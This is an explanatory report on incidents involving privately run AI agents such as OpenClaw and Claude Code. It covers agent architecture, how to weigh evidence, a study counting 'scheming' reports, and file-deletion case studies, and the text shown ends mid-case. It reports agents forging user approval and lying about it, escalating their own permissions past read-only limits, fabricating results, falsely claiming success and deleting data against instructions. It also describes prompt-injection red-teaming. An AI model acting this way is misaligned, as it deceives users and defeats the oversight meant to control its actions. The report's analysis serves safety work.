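# Safety incidents with AI agents run by private users

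## What a personally run AI agent is and who controls it

An AI agent is a language model that plans and uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal. It can search an inbox, run commands on a computer or fill in a web form, then use the result to choose its next step, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. A personally run agent is one that a private person sets up on their own computer or accounts. People have done this since 2023, and on a large scale since the end of 2025. Some of these agents have deleted data, run up bills, sent messages nobody asked for or harmed strangers.

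A personally run agent involves several parties. The model provider trains the model and usually serves it over the internet. The framework is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a schedule, and its developers may be a company or a loose group of volunteers. The operator sets up the agent, runs it and grants it access to files and accounts. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither made it nor runs it. Judging an incident requires knowing how the parts of the agent work together, so that one can work out which party made the decisive choice.

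### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Personally run AI agents of this kind date from spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, wrote the simpler BabyAGI. Both programs ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a continuous loop, with no person typing between prompts. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima's original version did not carry out the actions it proposed, but that other developers soon built versions that did. Kahn also warned that repeated model calls could lead to large bills, and that agents could make purchases and appointments the user never intended.

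In 2025, commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began running the same loop on programmers' own machines. They read and change files and run commands in the user's folders. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

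OpenClaw is a more general assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay in November 2025, and it went through several more names before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so this figure measures attention, not the number of agents running. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies it as version 2026.8.1 and lists changes to areas including installation, memory, skills, automations and security.

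In its announcement, OpenClaw reported 933 contributors to that version and 106 releases in the 230 days before work on it began. The pace of releases matters more for judging an incident, because the differences between an OpenClaw agent from February 2026 and one from November 2026 can affect what the agent does. The version and date therefore belong in any account of a failure.

### The agent loop

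Frameworks of this kind all run a version of the same loop. For example, an operator might write from a phone, "When does the school play start? There's an email about it."

1. The framework assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the framework's base instructions, descriptions of the available skills, the operator's standing files, the conversation so far and the new message.
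2. It sends this text to the model provider as an API call, an ordinary request from one program to another over the internet.
3. The model returns either a reply in words or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, in this case an email search for "school play".
4. The framework checks that the inputs have the right form, runs the search with the operator's login and adds the result to the context.
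5. It sends the longer context back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call, which the framework delivers to the chat and saves.

The sequence comes from OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. In this design, the model produces text and the framework turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses the inbox directly.

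A rule enforced by software therefore works very differently from a rule written as an instruction to the model. OpenClaw lets an add-on inspect every tool call before it runs and block it, whatever the model has written. If the block holds until a person allows the action, it is an approval gate. An operator can also just write "ask me before you delete anything". That sentence becomes part of the context and makes the model more likely to ask and less likely to delete, but if the model requests the deletion anyway, the framework does not check the request against the sentence.

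The loop also puts everything the model receives into one stretch of text, so the school's email sits alongside the operator's question and the model has to infer which parts are instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly treats text in an email, web page or file as an instruction.

### The context window and compaction

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words averaging about four characters in English. Long conversations and large tool results fill it. When space runs short, OpenClaw replaces the earlier text with a summary and leaves the recent messages unchanged. This process, called compaction, is on by default. The whole conversation stays on disk, but the model works from the summary and the recent messages.

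OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how, as of late 2026, the software replaces older conversation with a summary. With a window of a million tokens, compaction starts at 750,000. The model that writes the summary receives at most 160,000 characters of the old conversation, or about 40,000 tokens, which is roughly a twentieth of what the summary replaces. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the share would be about a quarter. Half of the 160,000 characters go to the newest of the old messages. A quarter go to the operator's earlier messages, each cut to 2,000 characters. If those messages don't all fit, the software takes a selection spread evenly over the conversation, so an instruction that the operator gave only once, early on, may be left out.

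The developers know this and have built in some protection. Before compaction, the framework prompts the agent to save important notes to its memory files, and afterwards it checks the summary for pending requests and exact identifiers. If the checks keep failing, it stores the best summary it has and shows a warning. But if summarization times out and there is no earlier summary to reuse, OpenClaw can remove the older messages without a new summary, and it posts no notice in the chat. An operator could then easily believe that a rule given that morning still applied.

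### What makes up an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw runs as a background program, called the Gateway, on the operator's computer or a rented server. The Gateway connects a model the operator chooses to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. Directing the agent feels like texting a person, and the operator may be far from the machine it acts on.

The agent's standing instructions are plain text files in a folder called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, and MEMORY.md the facts and decisions to keep long term. The framework loads AGENTS.md and SOUL.md into the context in every session. MEMORY.md is meant only for the operator's private main session, so a rule written only there is missing when the agent acts in a group chat. By default, the framework also cuts files longer than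 20,000 characters, so part of a long rulebook may never reach the model.

These files serve as the agent's memory, because the model has none between sessions. In the template for OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the developers tell the model, "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity". *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents, and notes that an agent can modify all of these files, including its own operating instructions. In a ready-made AGENTS.md, the developers also ask the agent to keep SOUL.md, which contains its boundaries, up to date. If something goes wrong after a few weeks, the agent may be following instructions that the operator neither wrote nor read.

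A skill is an add-on folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Operators can write their own or take them from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, ClawHub held more than 13,700 community skills, and an agent with access to it can search for and load a skill on its own. The agent can therefore end up following instructions that strangers wrote and its operator did not choose.

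### Acting without a message

OpenClaw also has two ways to start the loop without anyone writing to the agent. A cron job is a task that the scheduler runs at a set time, such as a briefing every morning at seven. A heartbeat wakes the agent periodically so that it can act without a new message from its operator. Other frameworks also have both. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes heartbeats in Hermes Agent, which allows one as often as once a minute.

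OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval is 30 minutes, though its documentation from spring 2026 lists an hour for some operators who logged in through Anthropic. According to that documentation, the framework sent the model a fixed prompt at each heartbeat, telling it to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, not revive old tasks from earlier chats, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The framework then discarded that reply. It skipped the heartbeat if the file existed but was empty, but if there was no file, the heartbeat went ahead and the model decided what to do.

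During a heartbeat, the agent ran a full turn of the loop with its usual tools. By default, the framework did not send the resulting message to any chat, and the browser view hid the heartbeat prompts and empty acknowledgements. An operator scrolling back through the chat after an incident could therefore miss the turn in which the incident began, although the saved transcript could still contain the hidden prompts and acknowledgements.

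Under OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates one ordinary scheduled job, "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default but reports to the operator by direct message. The software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs. That file is therefore useful for reconstructing an incident from the spring, and the job list for investigating a recent one.

Bau Lab at Northeastern University has published two rather different accounts of how much its agents do on their own. Its web page, *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, describes agents setting up their own email without being told how, and repairing it at three in the morning. In the lab's research paper, Shapira and colleagues write that the email accounts took significant human assistance, that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that the agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal,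 even when instructed to act autonomously. I think the paper is the better guide because it includes the failures, though it covers only two models from early 2026.

In one of its examples, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. A schedule and this vague instruction were enough to make it answer the same messages over and over, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers tried having the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread mail.

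### Who decides and who can see

Shapira and colleagues divide influence over an agent between the provider, who shapes it through training and system-level constraints, and the owner, who shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. The agent framework's developers should be counted separately, because their defaults apply wherever the owner has not changed them.

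| | Decides | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model behaves after training, what it refuses, the terms of service | The context and the output of every call it serves; nothing if the model runs on the operator's machine |
| Framework's authors | How the loop and compaction work, the default instructions and schedule, which checks exist | Their own code, and what operators choose to report |
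| Operator | Which model, tools, accounts and skills the agent gets, its instructions and schedule, which checks are on, when to stop it | The files, settings and transcripts, and the effects on the operator's own machine and accounts |

The framework usually determines which instructions remain after an agent's conversation history is compacted. But when an agent uses OpenAI's models through a direct API key, OpenAI's servers can do the compaction. OpenAI then chooses which messages to keep, and may not keep all of the operator's.

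"Operator" can also mean more than one person. OpenClaw's *Trust model* counts anyone who can change the Gateway's settings as a trusted operator, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one person or a team whose members trust each other, but not strangers sharing an agent. Being able to message the agent does not make someone its operator, but the framework may still let their messages start an action. This happened repeatedly in the February experiment, where the researchers deliberately did not follow OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people a direct channel.

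The text of emails the agent reads, commands it requests and the results that come back can all pass through the provider's servers. That text may not show whether anyone was watching, whether a backup existed or whether a deletion really took place. In the February experiment, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash pressed it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email client instead. It then announced that the reset was complete, which would have looked like success to someone reading only the conversation. In fact, Ash had lost access to its mail and had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

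The framework's developers are even further removed from the running agent. OpenClaw stores its transcripts in a database on the operator's machine, so the operator usually holds the best evidence about an incident and may also be the person most embarrassed by it.

### Which cases count

An agent runs outside lab control when someone other than the model provider chooses its permissions, instructions, running time and supervision. The provider may still serve the model, and the model's training affects every output, but the operator decides, for example, whether to give the agent a mailbox password or leave it running overnight.

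Agents that run on open-source frameworks such as AutoGPT and OpenClaw are the central case. The operator's choices matter most with these agents, since an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach the files and credentials on it. The operator can limit this access by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, accounts and networks it can reach.

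Commercial coding agents on users' own machines also count as personally run agents, but they should be labelled as commercial. The model provider also wrote the framework for Claude Code and Codex, so it chose the default instructions and built the permission checks. The user still decides which folder to open, what to approve and when to leave the agent unattended. Unlike a failure in OpenClaw, a failure in one of these agents may therefore be evidence about the model provider's product design. The distinction can blur because OpenClaw can run Codex or Claude's command-line program as the engine inside an agent, which puts two frameworks in use, each with its own rules for compaction.

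Tests that AI companies run on their own agents are useful for comparison but fall outside the definition, because the company sets the permissions and supervision as well as supplying the model. The Northeastern experiment partly fits the definition. Its operators were independent of the model providers and used the public software, but they staged the failures on isolated machines, with looser permissions than the defaults. The experiment is good evidence of what an OpenClaw agent can do, but it doesn't measure how often private users' agents do it.

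## How to establish that an incident happened and how common incidents are

Many incidents with personally run agents become public through social media posts, sometimes with a screenshot. To judge such a post, readers need to know what the evidence behind it can prove. If a headline reports hundreds of incidents, they also need to know how the incidents were counted.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

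The best evidence is a record that software other than the model made at the time, such as a log of the commands that ran, a mail server's list of deleted messages or a provider's bill. A command log can establish what ran, when and in which folder, and a bill can establish how much usage the provider charged to an account. Neither establishes why it happened. The charges on a bill, for example, could have come from the agent or from a thief who copied the operator's API key, the secret code that ties usage to an account. An agent that can run any command can also alter a log on the same machine.

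The framework's transcript of the conversation needs more care, because the model may have written a line that appears to come from the operator. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, reports a case in which Claude wrote itself a message approving a deployment, deployed the website, deleted files in the process and then told the user that the approval had come from them. The centre has run a Loss of Control Observatory since February 2026, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) relays a similar case from it, in which an agent imitated the user's writing style to invent an order to delete a source code folder. Anyone investigating an incident should therefore check whether the operator's chat app holds the same messages as the transcript.

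The operator's first-hand account comes next. Only the operator can say what they wanted, what they had told the agent earlier and what is now missing. But operators are often guessing about the cause, since many were not watching at the time and it is more comfortable to blame the model than their own settings. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said her OpenClaw agent kept trying to delete emails because compaction had removed her instruction to ask first. She could see the deletions, but confirming her explanation would require the transcript.

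An anonymous screenshot is weaker evidence because there is nobody to ask about what lies outside the frame. Even a genuine one proves only that certain words appeared on a screen. Screenshots can be forged in minutes, and cropping can make a genuine one misleading. In one of the cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to manipulate the user's impressions. The user had apparently asked for a mocking tone, which a tighter crop would have hidden. A public link to a shared chat is better evidence because the user can't alter the conversation, but these links only show chatbot conversations, not commands run on someone's computer.

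A press report that only repeats a post is no stronger evidence than the post itself. A reporter adds evidence by seeing the logs or by getting the provider or another witness to confirm something, so it helps to check whether the report describes either. Details also change when they are retold. The Sina article gives a rise in incidents as 93.67% in its text and 93.76% in its headline. The headline also dates all 1,664 of the observatory's incidents to 2026, while the text gives only an end date.

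The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, although posts often feature it prominently. When an operator asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a plausible answer from whatever text is in its context window. It has no record of the computation that led to the deletion, and after compaction it may not even have the original exchange. Several of the cases in *Scheming in the wild* include a confession. One agent, when its user confronted it, attributed its advice on a system design to a "control bias" in favour of keeping itself at the centre. Another wrote that it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". Accusing questions invite such confessions, so a confession proves little about motive. It can still be a useful lead, because the operator can search the log for any command the agent names.

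### Two weak cases

A report from October 2026 describes the loss of a Windows C: drive, which normally holds Windows itself, but nobody established the cause. An account like this can make it credible that the data disappeared, but blaming an agent requires knowing which command deleted it. Without that, the operator's own mistake, an unrelated program or a disk fault all remain possible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a loss that is much easier to attribute. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and the agent ran Windows' folder-removal command on the root of the D: drive.

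Losing a system drive also tends to destroy the best evidence, including an OpenClaw agent's transcripts. The messages in the chat app and the model provider's copy of the calls may survive, and the operator should save both before reinstalling. Until someone produces such records, the C: drive case should be listed as a data loss of unknown cause.

On Moltbook, it is often unclear whether an agent was involved at all. Matt Schlicht launched this internet forum for AI agents on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and humans are only supposed to read. Screenshots soon spread that appeared to show agents discussing philosophy, trade unions and a secret language of their own. But at first the site could not check whether an agent had written a post. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, posted there by copying the commands that the site gives to agents. For a time, an unsecured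 database also let anyone take control of any agent on the forum. In February the site added a puzzle that language models solve much faster than people, but a person can use a script to pass the puzzle to a model.

Even if an agent wrote a Moltbook post, its operator may have told it what to write. A screenshot of the post therefore proves only that an account published the text. To show that the agent acted unprompted, an investigator would need the transcript from the operator's machine, including the heartbeat or scheduled job that started the turn and the agent's standing instructions at the time.

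### Counting incidents from posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to count incidents from this kind of material, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted to know whether behaviour that researchers had provoked in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. They took posts made on X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four stages.

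| Stage | What the researchers did | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Had a cheap language model discard posts that were clearly unrelated | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its images, score the evidence from 0 to 9, and kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
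| Merging | Grouped posts about the same event and removed experiments | 698 incidents |

The 183,420 items that the abstract calls transcripts are posts with a picture or a shared chat attached that passed a loose filter. The researchers told the pre-screening model to rate a post higher when in doubt, so that it would miss little. They told the scoring model, when unsure, to choose the lower of two scores and assume a mundane error.

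A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks like misalignment (acting against the user's or developer's intentions), covertness (hiding something from them) or both. A mundane explanation must also be less plausible. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent publicly shamed a maintainer of the software library matplotlib for rejecting its code. Since about three quarters of the incidents received the minimum score of 5, the total depends heavily on where that minimum is set. With a minimum of 6, it would have been 182.

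To merge duplicates, the researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then compared groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They accept that they may have missed some duplicates and merged some separate events.

They also tested the scoring. Two experts graded 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus. That is decent, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for. In the full set, only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more, so even a small error rate could account for many of the high scores. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one post in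 a thousand, it would produce about 183 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

The total also includes incidents involving systems other than personally run agents. In one, the chatbot Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers for a user's submissions for months. In another, Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon's cloud division was using internally, caused a 13-hour outage. Across the whole set, the researchers judged most of the harm to be minor or easy to reverse, with a few moderately severe exceptions.

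### Whether "scheming" is the right word

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count a wider category of "scheming-related" incidents. This category includes behavior that is only misaligned or only covert, and anything else that might be a precursor to scheming or help explain it. For example, an agent that openly deletes files against instructions can qualify.

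"Scheming" implies a plan, but many of these agents may simply have failed at the task. In one case that the researchers list as strategic deception, Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved some files to disk and confirmed this twice when the user asked. The material existed only in its context window, and compaction erased it. A model that had lost track of what it had done could have given the same answers.

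The researchers concede much of this. They call the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and say that misunderstanding instructions or failing to foresee consequences may better explain the more severe harms, including the deleted databases. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect what produced its behaviour, which weakens cases that rely on incriminating reasoning.

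Some cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then escalated its permissions and wrote a file anyway. A Gemini agent edited a configuration file to change its own access from read to write. These agents got around a restriction, and it seems fair to call that misaligned, but it doesn't show whether they were hiding anything. "Acted against instructions" would describe most of the 698 incidents without assuming a motive.

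*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, scores each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It lists 44 incidents, 25 of which involve both. It includes only cases in which the agent deliberately acted against the user's intention, so it too requires a judgement about what the agent knew, but readers can at least see whether each case is evidence of overreach, deception or both.

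Whichever word is right, an operator still needs to check the disk when an agent says it has saved the files.

### The rise in reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The daily average rose from 2.0 to 10.0. An increase this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹² in one of their statistical tests).

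The rise in incidents could simply reflect more talk about misbehaving AI, so the researchers compared it with two baselines. Posts that passed the pre-screening rose from 31,159 to about 53,450 a month, a 1.7-fold increase. Posts that mentioned AI together with any negative reaction rose from 151,683 to 192,479, a 1.3-fold increase. Incidents grew much faster than either. The share of pre-screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

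This is reasonable evidence that something besides general discussion of AI increased. But both baselines measure how much people post about AI, not how much they use agents. OpenClaw and several models built for long agent tasks came out during the study period. Reports with clearer evidence also score higher, so the count would rise if users learned to post fuller screenshots. The researchers say they cannot separate the effects of more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave.

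The number of reported incidents is the number of agent runs, times the incidents per run, times the share of incidents that users post. Suppose that runs doubled over the five months and that users became 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident. Incidents per run would then need to rise only 1.4-fold to produce the whole 4.9-fold increase in reported incidents. If runs had tripled, incidents per run would not need to rise.

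The observatory has continued the count and recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina. June was a low starting point, with 5.3 incidents a day, about half the rate in the last month of the original study. July's 9.9 a day only returned the rate to its early March level. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) nevertheless presents the near-doubling as a sign of worsening deception and misalignment. The record was 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day. If the observatory's methods stayed the same, that is about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

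By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) adds that the share of cases with more serious consequences had grown. It also reports the observatory's warning that the figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

### Why 0.38% is not a failure rate

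Dividing 698 incidents by 183,420 posts gives 0.38%, which is the share of suspected incidents that were confirmed under stricter grading. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about an agent that sorted the inbox correctly, and the search terms would normally exclude such posts. Dividing by all 3.4 million collected posts would give 0.02%, even though the agents' behavior would be the same.

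Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong, including uneventful ones, and the number of incidents that nobody posted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their count of incidents is almost certainly too low, because many users don't notice incidents, don't have an account on X or can't share their employer's data. Without both numbers, almost any rate is possible. If users posted one incident in a hundred and agents made 100 million runs, the rate would be 0.07%. If users posted one in ten and agents made a billion runs, it would be 0.0007%, a hundred times lower. These inputs are invented, but nothing in the study rules out either pair.

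The available usage figures don't fill the gap:

- OpenClaw's GitHub stars measure attention, not use.
- Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents in February, but they belonged to only 17,000 owners, about 88 agents each. By June it listed 2.9 million, of which it had linked about 207,000 to a verified human. Registering an agent also doesn't mean running it.
- Anthropic's figure of 20 hours a week for the average Claude Code user comes closest, since it measures use. Turning it into a denominator would require the number of users and some idea of how many separate tasks fit into those hours.

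Model providers could estimate base rates better because they serve most of the calls, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest using providers' internal monitoring data for this. That data would still leave out models that run on operators' own machines. Alternatively, a panel of operators could agree in advance to share every transcript for a month, including the uneventful ones. Even a few hundred people would supply both the number of incidents and the total amount of use to compare it with, at least for fairly common failures.

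The researchers compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. The comparison suits the data well because such reports can show that a problem exists and deserves investigation, but not how many patients it affects.

### What the incident databases count

Two public databases collect AI incidents of all kinds, and both depend largely on the press. At the AI Incident Database, human editors create a numbered entry for each incident and attach the published reports about it. Sources on the same incident can disagree about whether the harm occurred. The database's entry on Yue's inbox has one report, from Business Insider. According to the entry's title, the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails, but *Scheming in the wild* says that hundreds were deleted or archived in what appears to be the same event.

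Database entries can be created months after the incidents they describe. Yue's incident is dated 23 February 2026, but the editors created its entry on 18 June. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) therefore includes it among the 148 new entries from May to July, numbered 1471 to 1618. A chart of entries by creation date partly reflects the editors' workload as well as when incidents happened.

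If a later incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the database's editors treat it as a "variant" under the first entry. This keeps the list readable, but a fault that affects a thousand OpenClaw users can appear as one incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the same database's reports into categories, and a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers. Better sorting may help people find cases, but it can't recover those that never reached the database. Because the tracker uses the same reports, a trend in it doesn't independently confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database.

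The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated incident monitor. Its software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event and labels each group an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if harm plausibly could occur. By about the start of November 2026, the monitor held some 18,700 incidents and hazards.

Grouping articles prevents some double counting, but what counts as one incident can be odd. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* is a single incident built from at least 15 news articles about the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Nearly 700 cases therefore count as one incident, the same as a single deleted inbox, and the observatory's July figures were counted as another incident a few months later. The machine-written labels also vary between articles about the same study. The software classified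 14 of them as reporting harm that had occurred, and the remaining one as a "hazard" with no direct harm reported.

Press interest affects which incidents reach both databases, before any editor or software selects them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, and they suggest that journalists prefer stories with a death, a large measurable loss or a strong human angle. The Business Insider article on Yue opens with the irony of her job. If an accountant had lost the same emails, the press would probably not have covered it, and the incident would not have entered the database.

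## How agents deleted files and databases

Most of the agents in these cases deleted files by running a command, which is riskier than moving them to the recycle bin. On Mac and Linux, the usual command is `rm -rf`, where `r` deletes a folder and everything inside it and `f` turns off requests for confirmation. The Windows equivalent is `rd /s /q`. Both commands bypass the recycle bin, and a modern solid-state drive may soon permanently erase the freed space. Unless something restricts the agent, the command also runs with the operator's permissions, so an agent asked to tidy a code folder can also delete personal files elsewhere, such as family photos.

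To explain a deletion, an investigator has to identify the agent's task, the access it had, the command that destroyed the data and the false belief behind that command. "Belief" here means only what would have had to be true of the computer for the command to make sense. The investigator can often infer this belief from the command and the state of the disk, without relying on the agent's apology.

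In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI reported losing files that the agent had tried to move into a folder it had failed to create. Later that year, Google's Antigravity erased a user's D: drive, as described earlier. In December, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with a command that Docker quotes: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. The user lost documents, photos and the Keychain, which holds saved passwords, so Claude Code itself could no longer log in. Willison (2025) quotes Claude finding the stray `~/` in the user's log, which makes the command fairly certain but doesn't explain why the agent added it.

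### A correct command and the wrong folder

In other cases the command looks fine. Programs often store a folder's address under a name, called a path variable, and the computer substitutes the address when a command runs. On Macs and Linux machines, the variable HOME holds the address of the user's home folder. Suppose an operator called Ana asks an agent to test a program without changing her settings.

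1. When Ana logs in, her computer sets HOME to /Users/ana.
2. The agent creates an empty folder, /tmp/test, and sets HOME to that address so that the program will save its settings there.
3. The program runs and the test succeeds.
4. To tidy up, the agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which is supposed to delete /tmp/test.
5. However, the agent's framework opens a new session for each command, and every new session starts with HOME set to /Users/ana. The command deletes all of Ana's files.

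Running `echo "$HOME"` in the same session just before the deletion would reveal the problem, because the agent would see /Users/ana where it expected /tmp/test. A script can make this comparison and stop if the path lies outside /tmp. Rereading the command wouldn't help, because its text is the same whichever folder HOME points to. It would be safer still to store the path in a new variable, such as TEST_DIR, instead of reusing HOME. The new variable would be empty in the new session, and `rm -rf ""` deletes nothing.

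OpenAI traced several deletions in July 2026 to this kind of mix-up. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex team, said in a statement that GPT-5.6 would try to override HOME to define a temporary directory and then delete HOME by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He didn't say in that statement why the override failed, so the new session in step 5 is only one possible cause.

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost most of the home folder on a Mac that month. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer had given Codex a cleanup task in a highly autonomous mode. A sub-agent (an extra agent that the main one starts for part of the job) was reviewing the work when it reportedly replaced `$HOME` with the wrong path and ran `rm -rf` on Shumer's real home folder. It deleted a great deal before Shumer stopped the process.

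An address can also be corrupted when one program passes it to another. Gizmochina (2026) reported on a user who had asked an agent for a script to remove the cache folders that the programming language Python creates. The agent wrote it for PowerShell, a Windows command system, but the script passed the deletion to an older one, cmd.exe. The two systems treat a backslash before a quotation mark differently, and the address was reduced to a single backslash, which Windows interprets as the top of the current drive. The script then emptied the F: drive. Printing the variable in PowerShell would probably have shown the right address, because the address was corrupted afterwards. It would have been better to make cmd.exe print the address it received before it deleted anything.

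Sometimes an agent deletes the folder it meant to delete but is wrong about what the folder contains. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted nearly two decades of family photos. In a screenshot that Futurism quotes, Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. If so, listing the folder's contents first would have revealed the mistake. An agent that expects a folder to be empty can instead use `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders and otherwise stops with an error.

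One developer used Codex to write a cleanup script for an S3 bucket, which is online storage rented from Amazon. The script compared the files in the bucket with a list in a database and deleted any it didn't find there. According to dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*, it left 34 kilobytes out of 3 terabytes, though the developer's data was later saved. The comparison had evidently failed for almost every file. The developer expected hundreds of gigabytes of unwanted files, so a trial run that only added up the sizes of the files to be deleted would have shown that something was wrong.

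### The test copy that led to the real project

On Windows, a junction is a directory link that looks like an ordinary folder but opens another folder elsewhere on the disk. Programmers can use junctions to make the same files available in two places without copying them. A deletion script has to remove only the junction. If it follows the junction as though it were an ordinary folder, it deletes the original files.

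In September 2026, Claude Code deleted files from the live project of a developer named Craig, who was using it on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. Craig had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to other folders. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files in the live project's folders.

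The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script logged 55,550 deleted files. By Craig's count, 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the project.

The agent wrongly assumed that everything that appeared inside the mirror belonged to the mirror. Printing the file paths would not have exposed the mistake, because a file reached through a junction might appear as C:\mirror\data\prices.csv even though it is stored in C:\project\data. The agent needed to look for links first. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists the links in a folder and its subfolders. If it had listed any, the agent would have had reason to stop and find out where they led.

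The script also reached .git, the hidden folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. Craig admitted having no current copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The message quoted in the title of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) came only after the script had finished. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original Reddit post has since disappeared. The mechanism is plausible and the file counts add up, but all the reports depend on Craig's own analysis.

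### A safeguard tested on the real home folder

A month earlier, Claude had foreseen the danger of links, but its precaution led to an even larger deletion. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling the disk with files in /tmp, the folder for temporary data. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of /tmp, which the system would later clear.

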